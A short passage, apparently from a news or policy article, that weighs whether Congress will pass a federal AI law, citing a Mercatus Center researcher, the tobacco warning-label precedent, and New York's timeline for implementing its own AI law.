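A sudden event could move Congress before these slower pressures do. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told Reason that a major AI breakthrough or accident might push Congress to act. The tobacco case suggests that the resulting law could still be weak, since Congress responded to the Surgeon General's 1964 report by requiring only a mild warning label. Without such an event, Congress is unlikely to move quickly. None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a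 comprehensive AI law within a year, so New York will probably have most of 2027 to implement its own law.
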